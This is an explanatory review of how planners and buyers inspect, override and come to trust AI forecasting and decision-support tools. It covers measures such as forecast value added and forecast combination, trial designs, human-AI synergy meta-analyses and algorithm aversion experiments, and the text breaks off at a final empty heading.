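# Trust, inspection and override in AI decision-support tools for planners and buyers

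## What planners and buyers decide, and how they can inspect and override a tool

A decision-support tool is software that recommends a decision, which a person may accept, change or reject. Retailers, manufacturers and advertisers use these tools to decide how much to make, what to stock, what to charge and where to advertise. Users often change or ignore the recommendations, sometimes because they know better, but sometimes this leaves their employer worse off. Researchers have asked what users can see of how a tool works, what they can change in it, and whether either improves the final decision.

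The jobs differ mainly in which number each person estimates or sets. A demand planner estimates how many units customers will buy, usually for each stock-keeping unit (SKU), which is one product in one size and colour. A merchandise buyer chooses which products a company buys and in what quantity. A stock allocator divides the stock among shops, a price manager sets prices and markdowns, and an advertising buyer decides where to spend a budget and how much to bid for each placement. In general, "planner" means anyone who forecasts demand or decides how much stock or capacity goes where and when. "Buyer" means anyone who chooses what a company purchases, including advertising space.

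Most tools for planners and buyers make two calculations. The first predicts sales, customers' response to a price, or the chance that an advertisement leads to a purchase. The second searches for the action that best serves a goal, such as profit, within limits such as a budget. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a report by the consultancy BCG (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes newer planning software, including assistants that explain changes of plan in ordinary sentences and agents, still in early trials, that carry out some decisions themselves.

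Suppose a buyer at a clothing chain also allocates its stock, and a tool recommends sending 400 winter coats to one shop. The tool forecasts sales of 380 coats over the season, adds 60 as safety stock (a reserve in case demand exceeds the forecast) and subtracts the 40 already in the shop: 380 + 60 − 40 = 400. The figures are invented, but much stock software works in roughly this way. The buyer can send 400 coats, a different quantity, or none.

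### What a person can examine

Inspection means examining the data, rules, reasons or expected results behind a recommendation. For the coats it could take any of these forms:

| What the buyer examines | In the coat example | What it might bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Two winters of sales, the promotion calendar, the count of 40 coats in the shop | The shop closed for three weeks last January, so its sales history is too low |
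| Rule or model | Forecast plus safety stock minus stock in the shop | The sum ignores coats already on a lorry |
| Reasons for this recommendation | 90 of the 380 forecast sales come from a planned promotion | Head office has cancelled the promotion |
| Expected result | Likely sales, and likely leftovers in March, at 400 coats and at 300 | The last 100 coats add little profit |
| Past accuracy | Forecast and actual coat sales in this shop over earlier seasons | The forecasts have run high every year |

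None of these can replace the others. A buyer who learns that a promotion accounts for 90 coats still doesn't know how well the tool predicts promotions, and a good accuracy record won't show that this week's stock count is wrong. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, sorts the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is easy to forget, but a tool designed for T-shirts, which a shop restocks every week, may be unsuited to a coat that the chain buys once a year.

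Planners who override a tool because its data are wrong can look stubborn to outsiders. Garro and colleagues describe a medical-technology company whose planning system held lead times and capacity limits that did not match its real operations. The system overstated how much the company needed to produce, even when the demand figures were accurate, and planners had to override it by hand. Correcting the parameters and the process around them cut the demand signal by about $100 million within months. BCG sells this kind of repair work, so the case is not neutral evidence, but it shows that a high rate of overrides can result from a faulty tool.

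### Where a person can intervene

An override changes or replaces the tool's recommendation. The buyer who thinks 400 is too many can override the tool at several points, and which point they choose matters even if the final number is the same.

With an input override, the buyer changes something the tool calculates from, and the tool recalculates the order. Lowering the forecast from 380 to 300 gives 300 + 60 − 40 = 320 coats. With an output override, the buyer types 320 over the tool's 400. The shop gets the same delivery either way, but an output override leaves the forecast at 380, so any later calculation that uses it, such as next month's order, will start from a figure the buyer does not believe.

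A third way to intervene is to change the tool's constraints or goals. If the shop has room for only 350 coats and already holds 40, the buyer can enter that limit and the tool will send 310. The buyer can also change the target chance of not selling out. If the 60 coats of safety stock correspond to a 95% chance, and forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% target needs only about 47, and the recommendation drops to 387. The most drastic option is to switch the tool off for this shop or this product and decide by hand.

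For a doctoral thesis, *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) followed planners and their data at a British retailer of household and other non-grocery goods between 2017 and 2019. Each week, the company's SAP software used 120 weeks of sales data, the promotion plans and a calendar of events to forecast sales of every SKU in every store. Planners then adjusted the forecasts for weather, special occasions and changes to promotions. The company used the adjusted forecasts to order from suppliers, control stock and schedule staff, so a planner's change could also affect employees' shifts.

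The planners could overwrite the forecast, add or subtract units, or apply a percentage, either for one store or for all of them. Applying a percentage was by far the most common choice. They could also mark certain weeks with a label such as "Back to college", and the software would then estimate from past sales how much the event changed demand. Sroginis calls this judgmental model tuning. It is an input override, and in principle it is easier for planners because they only have to say when an event will happen, not how large its effect will be. In practice, the planners used too many labels. Some products had as many as 31 different event labels, and almost half of the labelling was for products with three or fewer weeks of sales history, which was too little for any software to estimate an effect.

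### How often forecasters change the numbers, and what they record

Forecasters routinely adjust statistical forecasts by hand. *Against Your Better Judgment* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports a survey of 149 forecasters, most of them American. According to Sroginis's tabulation, respondents on average based 25% of their forecasts on judgment alone and 25% on statistics alone. Another 33% were statistical forecasts that someone had adjusted, and 17% were averages of a statistical and a judgmental forecast. Judgment therefore played a part in three quarters of the forecasts. The survey is old. *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* (Fildes and Petropoulos, 2015), which reports a smaller survey of 42 forecasters, found that fewer forecasts, 14%, were based on judgment alone, but the share of adjusted statistical forecasts was if anything higher, at 37%.

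The share of forecasts that staff adjust varies widely between companies. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies, whose staff had adjusted 75% of them. At a food manufacturer the figure was 91%. At a retailer it was about 8%, but four people there handled over 26,000 forecasts a week, so each still changed about 500. A low adjustment rate may only mean that nobody had time to make more changes. At the retailer that Sroginis studied, planners adjusted about a quarter of SKUs at store level over two years, and 89% of these changes lowered the forecast.

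Records of why people made these changes are much poorer. In the survey, 69% of companies claimed to catalogue their reasons, yet Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Against your better judgment* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a working-paper version of the survey with 120 respondents, reports that reasons were written in unintelligible shorthand and none were stored in retrievable categories. Only 52.8% of those respondents ever reviewed whether adjustments improved accuracy. A decade later, Sroginis also found no strict procedure for justifying a change, and notes such as "Xmas" or "Increase".

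That retailer did not save the software's original forecasts, and it could extract its final forecasts only for one week ahead, although it planned 6 to 34 weeks ahead. Forecast value added is the forecast error before a human adjustment minus the error after it, so calculating it requires both versions of the forecast and the actual sales. Without both versions, the planners could not tell how reliable the unadjusted forecast was or whether their corrections helped.

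Writing down reasons may help in itself. The working paper cites an earlier study by Goodwin in which requiring written reasons cut unnecessary and damaging adjustments from 85% to 35%.

### Why a buyer might refuse the 400 coats

There are several hypotheses about why professionals refuse a tool they cannot examine or change. More than one can be true, and they call for different remedies.

One explanation for overrides is private information, relevant knowledge that the person has and the tool lacks. For example, a buyer may have heard that a rival shop across the street is about to close. Respondents to the working-paper survey gave similar reasons, with 51.4% rating promotions and advertising an important influence on their use of judgment and 45.5% saying the same of price changes. But a company knows its own promotions and prices in advance and could feed many of them to the software.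 *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the algorithm lacked. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for just over half of SKUs. Private information surely exists, but it is doubtful that it explains most overrides. If it does, overrides should improve forecasts where the person has real news, and a tool that accepts such news as an input should need fewer overrides.

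A second possibility is that the tool is designed for the wrong goal, or only part of the right one. The buyer may want a full rail of coats because an empty one makes a flagship shop look neglected. In the working-paper survey, 62.7% of respondents said they adjusted forecasts to reflect the unequal costs of forecasting too high and too low. The retail forecasters in the four-company study did this without saying so. Given a forecast of 500 units, they might enter 550 because they wanted enough stock to avoid running out. The software needed a separate field for that aim. Without one, other managers could easily mistake the 550 for a prediction of sales.

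Buyers are also responsible for the results. A buyer who has to explain unsold coats in March may find "the software recommended it" a weak defence, especially if nobody can explain the recommendation. Garro and colleagues report that even advanced adopters leave accountability for high-impact decisions with people, and that planners hesitate over recommendations they cannot interpret or reconcile with the business context. Managers seem content to leave decisions with people. In a 2026 survey by the software vendor RELEX, which the trade outlet Abasto covered in its *RELEX Report*, 54% of retail and manufacturing leaders preferred AI to recommend and humans to decide, while 10% would trust it to make supply chain decisions alone. If responsibility is the main obstacle, better accuracy will do little to remove it, and an explanation that the buyer can repeat to a superior may help more.

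Seeing a tool's past errors could also make people distrust it. In the companies behind the working paper, the software highlighted its most recent forecast errors, which prompted some of the adjustments that followed, although a few bad weeks are a poor sample of a tool's performance. This explanation is the closest to algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over an algorithm known to perform better, which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues studied in laboratory experiments. Distrusting a tool isn't algorithm aversion if the tool isn't known to perform better. Forecasters at one of the same companies would have been right to distrust their software because, without their knowing it, its forecasts were less accurate than a random walk, which simply repeats the latest sales figure.

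The influence of habit and status is harder to establish. The advisory firm Gartner (2025) expects 70% of large organisations to adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030, but says that "touchless" forecasting, which runs without regular human intervention, remains limited. It lists resistance from employees used to traditional practices as one cause, alongside missing data and a lack of clear vision among managers, so employee resistance is at most a partial explanation. Garro and colleagues likewise report that many planners go back to spreadsheets after a new system arrives, but spreadsheets are both familiar and easy to inspect, and planners could be returning for either reason.

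A tool may also threaten a buyer's status, since a buyer who approves every recommendation may start to wonder whether the company still needs a buyer. Fildes and Goodwin saw many tiny adjustments, as if forecasters wanted to show they had contributed, but they also acknowledge that some forecasters were hedging because their information was unreliable. If resistance comes from habit, it should fade with use. If it comes from the threat to status, people should accept a tool more readily when it leaves them a visible part in the decision, even if their part doesn't improve the result.

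### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See argue for a goal other than raising trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. For example, a buyer with 300 recommendations to clear before noon may accept many that she doubts.

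People can trust automation too little or too much, so persuading them to trust it more does not always help. Lee and See give an example of each error. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controls and so undermined their benefits, which is disuse. Misuse occurred on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

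A company should want appropriate reliance, which means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This requires trust that matches the tool's real ability, which Lee and See call calibration, and that distinguishes between its functions and circumstances, which they call specificity. The buyer might accept the number for a black coat that has sold steadily for five winters but closely check the number for a new cut with no sales history. Unsold stock alone doesn't show that the tool was wrong, since ordering 400 coats can be the best decision on the information available in September and still leave 70 unsold after a mild winter.

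The usual measure, adherence, is the share of recommendations that users carry out unchanged. It doesn't distinguish overrides that improve decisions from those that make them worse. For example, suppose two buyers each receive ten recommendations, two of them bad. One corrects the two bad ones, while the other spoils two good ones and leaves the bad ones alone. Both have an adherence of 80%, but the first ends with ten good decisions and the second with six.

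## How to tell whether an override helped

The two buyers each followed 80% of the tool's recommendations and differed only in the results of their overrides, so a company has to measure those results to tell them apart. For forecasts, the usual measure is forecast value added.

### Forecast value added

Suppose a tool forecasts sales of 100 units, the planner raises it to 130, and the shop sells 120. The tool missed by 20 and the planner by 10, so the forecast value added is 20 − 10 = 10 units. If the planner had entered 150, they would still have been right that the forecast was too low, but their error would have been 30 and the value added −10.

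One forecast is too little evidence to show whether overrides help, so companies average over many. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, describe a pharmaceutical forecasting system that has so far been tried only on synthetic data. For a fair comparison, they require that the forecasts before and after adjustment cover the same products and period, start from the same date and are measured against the same sales figures. If planners also record their reasons for each override, the company can check whether, for example, overrides for promotions help while overrides for weather don't.

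Whether overrides helped also depends on how the company adds up the errors. Fildes and colleagues report that adjustments helped just over half of SKUs, a measure that counts every SKU equally. But if a planner's overrides reduce the error by 5 units on each of six products and increase it by 40 units on each of four others, they improve most of the forecasts while raising the total error by 130 units.

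Recorded sales can also fall short of demand. Suppose the tool forecasts 100 units and the planner raises that to 130. Customers want 120, but the supplier delivers only 100. The shop sells 100, so the tool's forecast looks perfect and the planner's looks 30 units too high, although the planner's was closer to demand. Stockouts therefore make upward overrides look worse than they are. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend marking such periods in the data, because a stock count can't show how many sales the shop lost.

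### When the less accurate number is the better order

A more accurate forecast does not always produce a more profitable order. Suppose each missing unit costs a shop 9 in lost profit, each surplus unit costs it 1 in storage and markdowns, and demand is again 120. The tool's order of 115 falls 5 short and costs the shop 45. The planner's order of 140 leaves 20 surplus units and costs the shop 20. The planner's override has negative forecast value added because it raised the error from 5 to 20, but it saved the shop 25.

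This result reflects the costs, not just luck. An extra unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it is above 10%, because at 10% the expected saving (10% of 9) equals the expected loss (90% of 1). The best order is therefore the quantity that has a 90% chance of covering demand, which is usually well above the average forecast. If the costs were reversed, as they might be for fresh fish, the tool's 115 would cost 5 and the planner's 140 would cost 180.

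It makes sense to judge forecasts by their errors and orders by their costs. The retail forecasters who typed 550 when they expected to sell 500 would score badly on forecast value added even if the extra 50 units were worth having. But costs are harder to measure than errors. If a customer who can't find one coat buys another from the same shop, running out of the first coat cost the shop much less than 9, and the planner's large order may not have been worth it.

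### What a second forecast can add

A company can also average the two forecasts. In the first example, the average of 100 and 130 is 115, which misses actual sales by 5. Averaging works well here because the two forecasts fell on opposite sides of actual sales. If both had been too high, the lower one would have been closer than the average.

Bates and Granger analysed the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. Their formula assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average. Let s1 be the standard deviation of the tool's errors (roughly, their typical size), s2 that of the planner's errors, and r the correlation between them. An r of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they rise and fall together. If the tool gets weight w and the planner gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

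w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

and the weight that makes it smallest is

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

The table applies the formula to a tool with s1 = 10 and three different planners.

| Planner's s2 | Correlation r | Best weight for the tool | Combined deviation, best weights | Combined deviation, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 2/3 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
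| 10 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The planner in the top row is much less accurate than the tool but still cuts the typical error from 10 to 8.3. A planner with the same accuracy whose errors have a correlation of 2/3 with the tool's adds nothing. The planner in the bottom row is as accurate as the tool but makes almost the same mistakes, and so helps less than the weaker planner in the top row. A planner's contribution therefore depends on both skill and having different information from the tool. Someone who has spoken to customers may be more useful than someone who has studied the same sales history as the software, even if the second person forecasts better alone.

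In Bates and Granger's original example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits, an equal average of two statistical forecasts had a mean squared error of 150, against 188 for the better forecast alone. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined models' forecasts with managers' in five business situations, and the combination always beat either one alone. It raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They proposed giving the model and the manager a weight of 50% each. Their forecasters included buyers of catalogue fashion, according to *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*.

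The formula gives 0.69, but a company has to estimate its inputs from past errors and can get them wrong. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* explains that equal weights avoid this estimation error but ignore what the past shows about each forecaster. In the table, equal weights lose little accuracy for the first planner, but for the second they lose enough to make the combination worse than the tool alone.

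A later study, *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009), tested the 50/50 rule at a Dutch-based drug company. Local experts in 37 countries received a statistical forecast of monthly sales, based only on past sales, and then made their own. For each country and each of 12 forecast horizons, the study calculated which weighting of the two forecasts would have given the smallest error. A mixture of the two was best in 89% of the 444 cases, and the best weight averaged about 0.5. The 89% overstates the benefit of combining forecasts, because the study chose each weight using the same sales it was supposed to predict. Blattberg and Hoch's evidence is stronger on this point because they used cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting it.

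The best weights in the drug company also varied a lot between experts, so a company with good records might give some experts more weight than others. For the nearest months, actual sales fell between the model's forecast and the expert's in only about 27% of cases, while in about 35% the expert had moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

Another approach is to ask the planner a narrower question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compared asking people for their own forecast with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have. A buyer who knows that a rival shop is closing, for example, can give a full forecast only by estimating normal sales, which the tool does more consistently, and then adding the effect of the closure. Any random error in the estimate of normal sales carries into the final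 number. Asking only for the adjustment, say 20 extra units, avoids that error. The paper's theory predicts that the narrower question produces more accurate forecasts when people are inconsistent in using the information they share with the algorithm, and its experiments with students and online workers supported this. The advantage shrinks when people are also inconsistent in using their private information, and a perfectly consistent forecaster would gain nothing.

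Asking the narrower question might also discourage what *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls naive advice weighting. The hypothesis is that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's using about the same weights each time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. A buyer should instead move far from the tool's number after learning that a rival is closing, and keep the number when there is no such news.

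Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, used human judgment to train the forecasting model, by repeatedly reweighting the person's judgment and the model's predictions. This was more accurate than letting people adjust the model's forecast or averaging their judgment with the model's predictions. A planner's judgment can therefore be worth more or less to a company depending on how the company uses it.

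### Why override records mislead

Comparing the cases people overrode with the cases they left alone can give the wrong answer about whether overrides helped, because people choose which cases to change. Suppose a tool's forecasts are typically off by 10 units for steady products and by 40 for new ones. A planner leaves the steady products alone and overrides the new ones, cutting their error to 30. In the company's records, the error is 30 where the planner intervened and 10 where the planner did not. A manager could conclude that overrides triple the error, although they reduced it.

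A low error on overridden cases doesn't prove that the overrides helped, because a planner can achieve it by making small changes to easy forecasts without improving them. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also warn against ranking planners, because managers may give the difficult products to particular people, perhaps the best ones. They suggest reporting results by the reason for the override and by difficulty instead.

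Forecast value added avoids much of this because it compares two numbers for the same case. That works for forecasts because demand is usually the same whichever number the planner enters, but a price affects demand. If a tool recommends £20 for a shirt and a price manager charges £25, the company learns how many shirts it sells at £25 but not how many it would have sold at £20. Similarly, if an order runs out, the company doesn't learn how many more it would have sold with a larger one. To judge these overrides, a company needs a way to find out what would have happened without them.

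### Replays and randomised trials

The cheapest method is to replay old decisions. The company takes the tool's stored recommendations, works out what would have happened if it had followed them, and compares this with what did happen. The replay may use only what the company knew at the time. Kazemzadeh and Naderi give the example of a promotion calendar, which has to show the promotions planned as of the forecast date, not the ones that eventually ran. Using later information could make the tool look more accurate than it was.

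Replays work well for forecasts if the company has kept the original ones, but the retailer that Sroginis studied had not. They work less well for prices and stock, because the company has to guess how customers would have behaved. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control*, point out that nobody observes demand after a product sells out. It is also hard to model whether disappointed customers buy something else, wait or leave.

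A company can measure the value of overrides without guesswork by letting planners enter them as usual and applying only a random selection. Both the applied and the ignored overrides are for cases that planners wanted to change, so difficult cases no longer distort the comparison. If products whose overrides took effect earn £52 on average and those whose overrides were ignored earn £48, the overrides are worth about £4 each. Field trials with car-parts buyers and an experiment that blocked price managers' changes also intervened in overrides to measure their value.

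This design measures the average value of the overrides people make now. It doesn't show what would happen if they overrode more selectively, and the experiment may change their behaviour. Planners who learn that half their changes are discarded might put less thought into them, or exaggerate the ones they care about.

To test a whole policy, the company can instead randomise products or stores, allowing overrides in one group and forbidding them in the other. This comparison includes effects that the random draw misses, such as the time planners save when they have fewer forecasts to check. If the company adds a third group in which people decide without the tool, it can compare people alone, the tool alone and the two together. But stores differ a great deal, so a trial with only a few in each group may miss a modest effect.

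A trial can also overstate the benefit of overrides when products share stock space. Suppose a warehouse has room for 200 units, and two products each have a demand of 120. The tool stocks 100 of each, and both sell out. In a trial that allows overrides only on the first product, the planner raises its stock to 120, which leaves room for only 80 of the second. The first product then outsells the second by 40 units, so overrides appear to help a lot, but the company still sells 200 units in total because the override only moved sales from one product to the other.

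Chen and colleagues analyse this kind of spillover in trials that compare two forecasting methods. The usual alternative to randomising products is a switchback trial, which moves all products back and forth between the methods over time. This prevents products on different methods from competing for space, but stock left from one period carries over into the next. If the methods differ mainly in the average demand they predict, randomising products tends to exaggerate the benefit of the better method, while switchbacks tend to understate it. If they differ mainly in their estimates of how uncertain demand is, switchbacks usually exaggerate the benefit, while the bias from randomising products disappears as the number of products grows.

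They also propose randomising over products and periods together. Compared with randomising products alone, this reduces bias when the forecasting methods predict different average demand, but increases it when they differ in uncertainty. Their theory assumes immediate delivery and simple demand patterns, although simulations with data from the grocery retailer Dingdong Fresh supported it. They did not study human overrides, but a larger order takes up warehouse space whether it comes from an override or a higher forecast.

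### Comparing the team with the better of person and tool

None of these methods uses adherence as a measure of success. If users accept every recommendation, adherence is 100% but the team performs only as well as the tool alone, so users have to override some recommendations to do better. A company can also raise adherence without improving any decisions, for example by making overrides tedious to enter.

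Comparing a team of planners and a tool only with planners working alone is too generous to the team. Suppose the average error is 30 for planners alone, 15 for the tool alone, and 20 for planners with the tool. The tool has made the planners much more accurate, but the company would have done better still by using the tool alone.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where a person and AI together beat the person alone, from synergy, where they beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the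 combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The averages combine opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

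Decision tasks, which have a fixed set of options, showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The experiments found losses where the AI was already better than the person, which should worry a company whose tool forecasts better than its planners. But the results may not carry over directly. In the hotel-review and bird tasks, the person and the AI judged the same review or photograph, while a planner may have news that never reaches the tool. The experiments also measured only certain aspects of performance, and a company that the law requires to keep a person responsible may care more about augmentation than synergy.

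The pattern has held for newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the combination still did worse when they left out outlying experiments (g = −0.20). Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, but this may only mean that the explanations persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were.

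Combining judgments by formula seems to work better than letting a person look at the AI's answer and decide. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined humans and AI systems were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone. The humans and AI systems made different kinds of errors, which cancelled out, much as they do for the planner in the top row of the table.

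People may also need practice and feedback before they can tell when to override. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the task. With this feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better of person and AI alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The combination then did clearly worse without feedback (g = −0.31) and better with it (g = 0.30), though that gain was uncertain.

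None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, a company could help its planners by showing them how each override turned out. This would be harder than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues also note that late or noisy feedback teaches people less, and a planner who forecasts 34 weeks ahead waits almost eight months to learn whether an override helped.

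## Laboratory experiments on being allowed to change a forecast

Feedback may teach people when to override a tool, but it can also discourage them from using a tool that forecasts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed this second effect in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. In a later paper, they tested whether letting people change the algorithm's forecasts would remedy it.

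### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had later done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for ten paid predictions, each of which earned $1 if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

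Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, while seeing their own larger errors did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. The pattern was the same when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice the model's. It also held when they chose between the model and another participant. Of the people who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's, 83% saw the model do better. Even the people in this group chose the model less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

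Participants in the airline experiments thought the model more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. That finding counts against an older explanation for this behaviour, which is that people want a perfect forecast and think a person might produce one while an algorithm is bound to err. Participants did expect too much of both the model and themselves. Before seeing any forecasts, those in the larger of these experiments expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17, when the true figures were 6 and 2. But even among people who thought the model more likely to be perfect than they were, seeing it err cut the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

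### Letting people change the forecasts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, in print 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student. They learned that a model used only these facts and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In Study 1, 288 participants each made 20 forecasts in a laboratory. They earned $5 if their average error was within 5 percentiles, $1 less for each further 5 percentiles, and nothing above 25. Before starting, three of the four groups chose between relying on their own forecasts and using the model. Of these, one group could not change the model's forecasts, one could move each of them by up to 10 percentiles, and one could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. The fourth group did not have to choose, and its members saw all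 the model's forecasts and used them as they liked.

Study 2 repeated the task with 816 online workers and a top bonus of 50 cents. It compared letting people change the forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles with not letting them change the forecasts at all.

| Study | Permitted change to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
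| 1 | None | 32% | – |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.7 |
| 1 | Any amount on 10 of 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| 2 | None | 47% | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.0 |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.6 |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.3 |

Letting people change the model's forecasts greatly increased their use of it, but the size of the permitted change made no detectable difference. In both studies, every group that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not, because more of its members used the model. This benefit did not depend on their changes improving the forecasts. If each forecast can be moved by at most 2 percentiles, the changes can raise or lower the model's average error by no more than 2 percentiles.

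Study 3 tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how well they had done. Its 818 online workers made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. The unchanged forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from people who could make any change, and about as accurate as those from people who could make limited changes.

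Participants then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round. They could use the model alone, rely on themselves alone, or change the model's forecasts, with a limit for some groups and without one for others. In every group, more than 80% used the model in some way. The average errors were:

- 17.9 percentiles for people who made limited changes
- 18.2 for people who used the model alone
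- 20.3 for people who changed its forecasts freely
- 24.5 for people who relied on themselves

People chose their own method, so these four figures partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But whether a group could make limited or free changes was assigned at random, and the groups with limits did better overall. People who could adjust the model did better than people alone but not detectably better than the model alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation without synergy.

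People who use a model more often do not always forecast more accurately. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes an experiment in which 1,040 online workers ranked states by number of airline passengers. Letting them change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but this group was no more accurate than the group that could change nothing. Some people in it changed the forecasts so much that they lost the benefit of using the model.

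### Why 2 percentiles was enough

A wish to correct mistakes doesn't explain the results of Dietvorst and colleagues well, though they expected people to accept an imperfect algorithm if they could correct it. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people who wanted to correct errors should have found the 2-percentile limit less attractive than looser ones. They should also have used most of their allowance, but participants used only about half to two thirds of it on average. The studies did not test limits below 2 or above 10, where size might matter more.

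A wish for some control fits the results better. In their review *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) suggest that people may want control because they value choosing for its own sake, want responsibility for the outcome, or hope to learn from their mistakes. None of these reasons requires a large change to the forecast.

Control cannot be the full explanation, though. The 2015 participants who chose between the model and another participant had no say in the forecasts either way, yet seeing the model err still made them less willing to choose it. That result requires a separate cause, which Sunstein and Gaffe call asymmetrical forgiveness, meaning that people react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to a person's. They suggest that people sometimes forgive other people out of necessity, as when a patient has to see a doctor again after a wrong diagnosis.

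People want control over forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people a model's forecasts and others another person's. Letting participants change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted them from 46% to 69% for the model and from 21% to 41% for the other person. Being able to change forecasts therefore seems to reduce a general reluctance to hand over decisions, rather than a particular dislike of algorithms.

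Satisfaction is a third possible explanation. In Study 3, people who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who could not, and those with a limit were as satisfied as those without one. But participants in the first two studies chose the model before they had used it, so satisfaction with using it can't explain their choice. It might explain why people keep using a model. In Study 3, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose the model alone for the second round, against 12% of those who had not. Even this is uncertain, because those who could not make changes had only looked at the model's forecasts. They may have been bored, and they had received no feedback that might have lowered their opinion of their own forecasting.

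### When people prefer the algorithm

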